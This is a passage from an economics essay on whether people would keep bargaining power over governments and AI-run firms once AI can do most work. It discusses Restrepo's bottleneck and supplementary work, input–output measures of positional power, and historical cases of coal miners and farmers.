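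If Kümmel and Lindenberger were right about labour, workers would receive most of the income while contributing little to additional output, and a large share of spending would be weak evidence that anyone depended on them. Even so, the economies they studied might still have needed workers to run. An elasticity of 0.1 means that losing one worker in a hundred would cut output by about 0.1%, but the last few people who know how to run a power station may be worth far more than their share of the payroll.

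### Who would miss the human-run sector

The fall in total output when people stop working is also too broad a measure of their influence, because the loss may not hurt the people whose behaviour they want to change. Live music could account for most household spending in an economy where machines make nearly everything else. If the musicians went on strike, households would lose something they valued highly, but the army, the tax office and the AI-run factories would keep working. A few hundred technicians could stop all three if nobody else could repair the government's data centres, however small their pay was in the national accounts.

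The musicians would still have some indirect leverage, because they would pay less tax and buy less from AI-run firms while they weren't earning. But a government that can tax AI-run firms may not need the musicians' taxes, and those firms need customers only if they or their owners want something the customers' money can buy. In the simplest version of Baqaee and Farhi's model, with one kind of worker and no other scarce resource, a producer's importance to total output depends on what it supplies, not on what it buys. This result doesn't hold in more complicated economies, but it gives reason to doubt that being a large customer would protect people as well as being a necessary supplier.

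Even if powerful people enjoy live music as much as anyone else, a few dozen musicians could satisfy a ruling group of a thousand, so a boycott would work only if nearly all musicians joined. Courts have more influence if firms can't enforce contracts without them.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has asked which kinds of work an economy would leave to people if AI could do all of them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes two:

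- **Bottleneck work** has to expand if output is to grow without limit, or else the value of one more unit of it grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science, decision-making, policing and national security.
- **Supplementary work** can stay at the same level while output grows without limit, and one more unit of it never becomes extremely valuable. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

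Work can be a bottleneck in this sense even if people wouldn't badly miss it. In the two-sector example with σ = 2, the value of one more human-run unit keeps rising as AI-run output grows, so human-run work meets the definition. Yet withdrawing all of it would cause a 17% loss, and that loss would approach zero as AI-run output grew further. Restrepo's definition concerns growth, so it doesn't measure dependence, which is about what happens after a withdrawal.

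Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. This assumes that AI can do any job with some finite amount of computing and that computing capacity grows without limit. If only people did a bottleneck job, the value of one more unit of that work would keep rising until it exceeded the cost of the computing needed to do it, and firms would then automate the job. Supplementary work may stay with people because its value never rises that far.

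Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, people and computers simply add to each other's output. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

total output = A × (Q + P)

where Q is the economy's computing capacity, P is the capacity it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers together earn A × P. If P is 100 and A is 1, growth in computing has this effect:

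| Computing capacity Q | Total output | Total wages | Loss if everyone stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AI, as long as computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People could therefore become richer even as the economy almost stops depending on their work. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the automated economy "we would not be missed".

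The labour share exactly measures dependence in this table, since the loss in each row equals wages divided by output. But in the two-sector example with σ = 0.5, the economy depended completely on the AI-run sector, which received 1% of spending. The results differ because Restrepo's machines can produce anything people produce, so human work can never cost more than the computing that would replace it. The human-run sector in the example earns 99% of spending only because machines can't make what it sells.

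Restrepo recognises that some customers want a human touch, but argues that enough computing could make up for its absence. On this view, few people would insist on an ordinary human therapist if they could have an AI system that matched the world's best therapists, was always available and knew them perfectly. That is plausible for therapy but much less so for a football match or a friend's wedding speech, where part of the appeal is that a human is doing it. If buyers refuse any substitute, the price of such work has no ceiling and its share of spending could stay high.

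That exception would add little to people's influence over governments. Buyers are most likely to insist on a human in entertainment, hospitality and personal care, but states and AI-run firms depend most on energy, logistics and security, where hardly anyone cares who does the work. A human-run sector could therefore survive, and even dominate spending, because nobody with power has a strong reason to replace it.

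### Small groups with large influence

Sociologists have tried to measure the leverage of groups of workers using input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Luca Perrone, who studied Italian workers, called this leverage positional power, meaning the disruption workers can cause because of their industry's place in the economy. *The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977* (Wallace, Rubin and Griffin, 1989) applied the idea to the United States.

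Such tables can reveal indirect reliance. If a carmaker spends 10% of its revenue on electricity and 20% on steel, and the steelmaker spends 30% of its own revenue on electricity, the carmaker's reliance on electricity is at least 10% + 20% × 30%, or 16%. But the tables record payments, not how hard a supplier is to replace. A valve that costs $5 barely appears in them, even if a refinery can't run without it. The tables can also overstate reliance. The payments for Russian gas were real, but many of the buyers found alternatives.

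Coal miners are the best-known case of a group whose position gave it influence. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that industrial countries came to depend on coal that moved from a few large mines along a few railway lines. Miners, railway workers and dockers could stop the supply by striking together, and they used this power to help win wider voting rights and social insurance. Oil needed fewer workers and moved by pipeline and tanker, which made it easier for companies to get around a strike.

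Farmers are a harder case for the claim that influence follows dependence. In a 2013 review of agricultural policy, Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen reported that poor countries have tended to tax their farmers, while rich countries have tended to protect theirs with tariffs and subsidies. Yet farming makes up a larger share of the economy in poor countries. Because everyone needs food, that need can't explain why farmers' political success grew as their share of the economy shrank. Rich countries could often have bought the same food more cheaply abroad.

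The usual explanation is political. A small number of farmers can organise more easily than a large number, and each has a lot to gain from a subsidy. Each of the many other citizens pays only a little for it, particularly once food takes up little of their budgets, so few object. Farmers also vote, and in many countries rural districts have more seats than their population justifies.

The same objection applies to the miners, who had unions, newspapers and eventually members of parliament. Their position in the economy would have brought them little influence if they had been unable to act together. So an economy's dependence on a group isn't enough to give that group influence, and the farmers show that it isn't always necessary.

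Still, the farmers' success is weak evidence about what a lobby could achieve in a largely automated economy. Their methods worked because governments had to win elections and generally obeyed the results. If states respect elections partly because they need their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, the farmers were relying on the state's need for the whole population. A lobby of human teachers or musicians could do as well while states still had that need, but without it, good organisation might not be enough.

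### The incentive to find a replacement

The more one side depends on another, the stronger its reason to end that dependence. In the two-sector example with σ = 0.5, buyers are as satisfied as they would be with 99 units of each good. Suppose engineers then find a way for machines to make the human-run good as cheaply as the other good. The economy could produce 2,525 units of each, more than 25 times the earlier equivalent of 99. People would still make their 50 units, but their share of spending would drop from 99% to 1%. If they stopped working, the economy would lose 1% of its output instead of all of it.

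Bottlenecks have also slowed growth in real economies, though by much less. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US productivity grew by 68% between 1948 and 2014, and would have grown by 87% if spending hadn't shifted towards industries where productivity was growing slowly.

Using the power that comes from dependence can speed up the search for a replacement. Russia's gas cut-off pushed German companies to find other suppliers, and a successful strike by the last human grid operators would strengthen the case for automating the grid. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as soon as AI alternatives exist. An employer's credible threat to install them may be enough to weaken a union.

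The organisations in a human-run sector would also find it hard to act together. Baqaee and Farhi note that buyers find it hard to substitute one sector's products for another's but easy to switch between firms in the same sector. An economy might be unable to function without teachers but easily manage without any particular school. A sector made up of thousands of competing schools, clinics and theatres would therefore have much less bargaining power than a calculation for the whole sector suggests, unless some organisation could call them all out on strike at once.

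Governments could reserve some bottleneck work for people by law, but the economic loss would depend heavily on the job. Reserving all factory work would give up most of the benefit of automation, so firms and voters would press for exceptions. Requiring a person's consent before anyone connects a new data centre to the grid might delay each project by only a few days. The people whose consent was needed could bargain over how the data centre was used, and as long as they rarely refused, its owners would save very little by replacing them.
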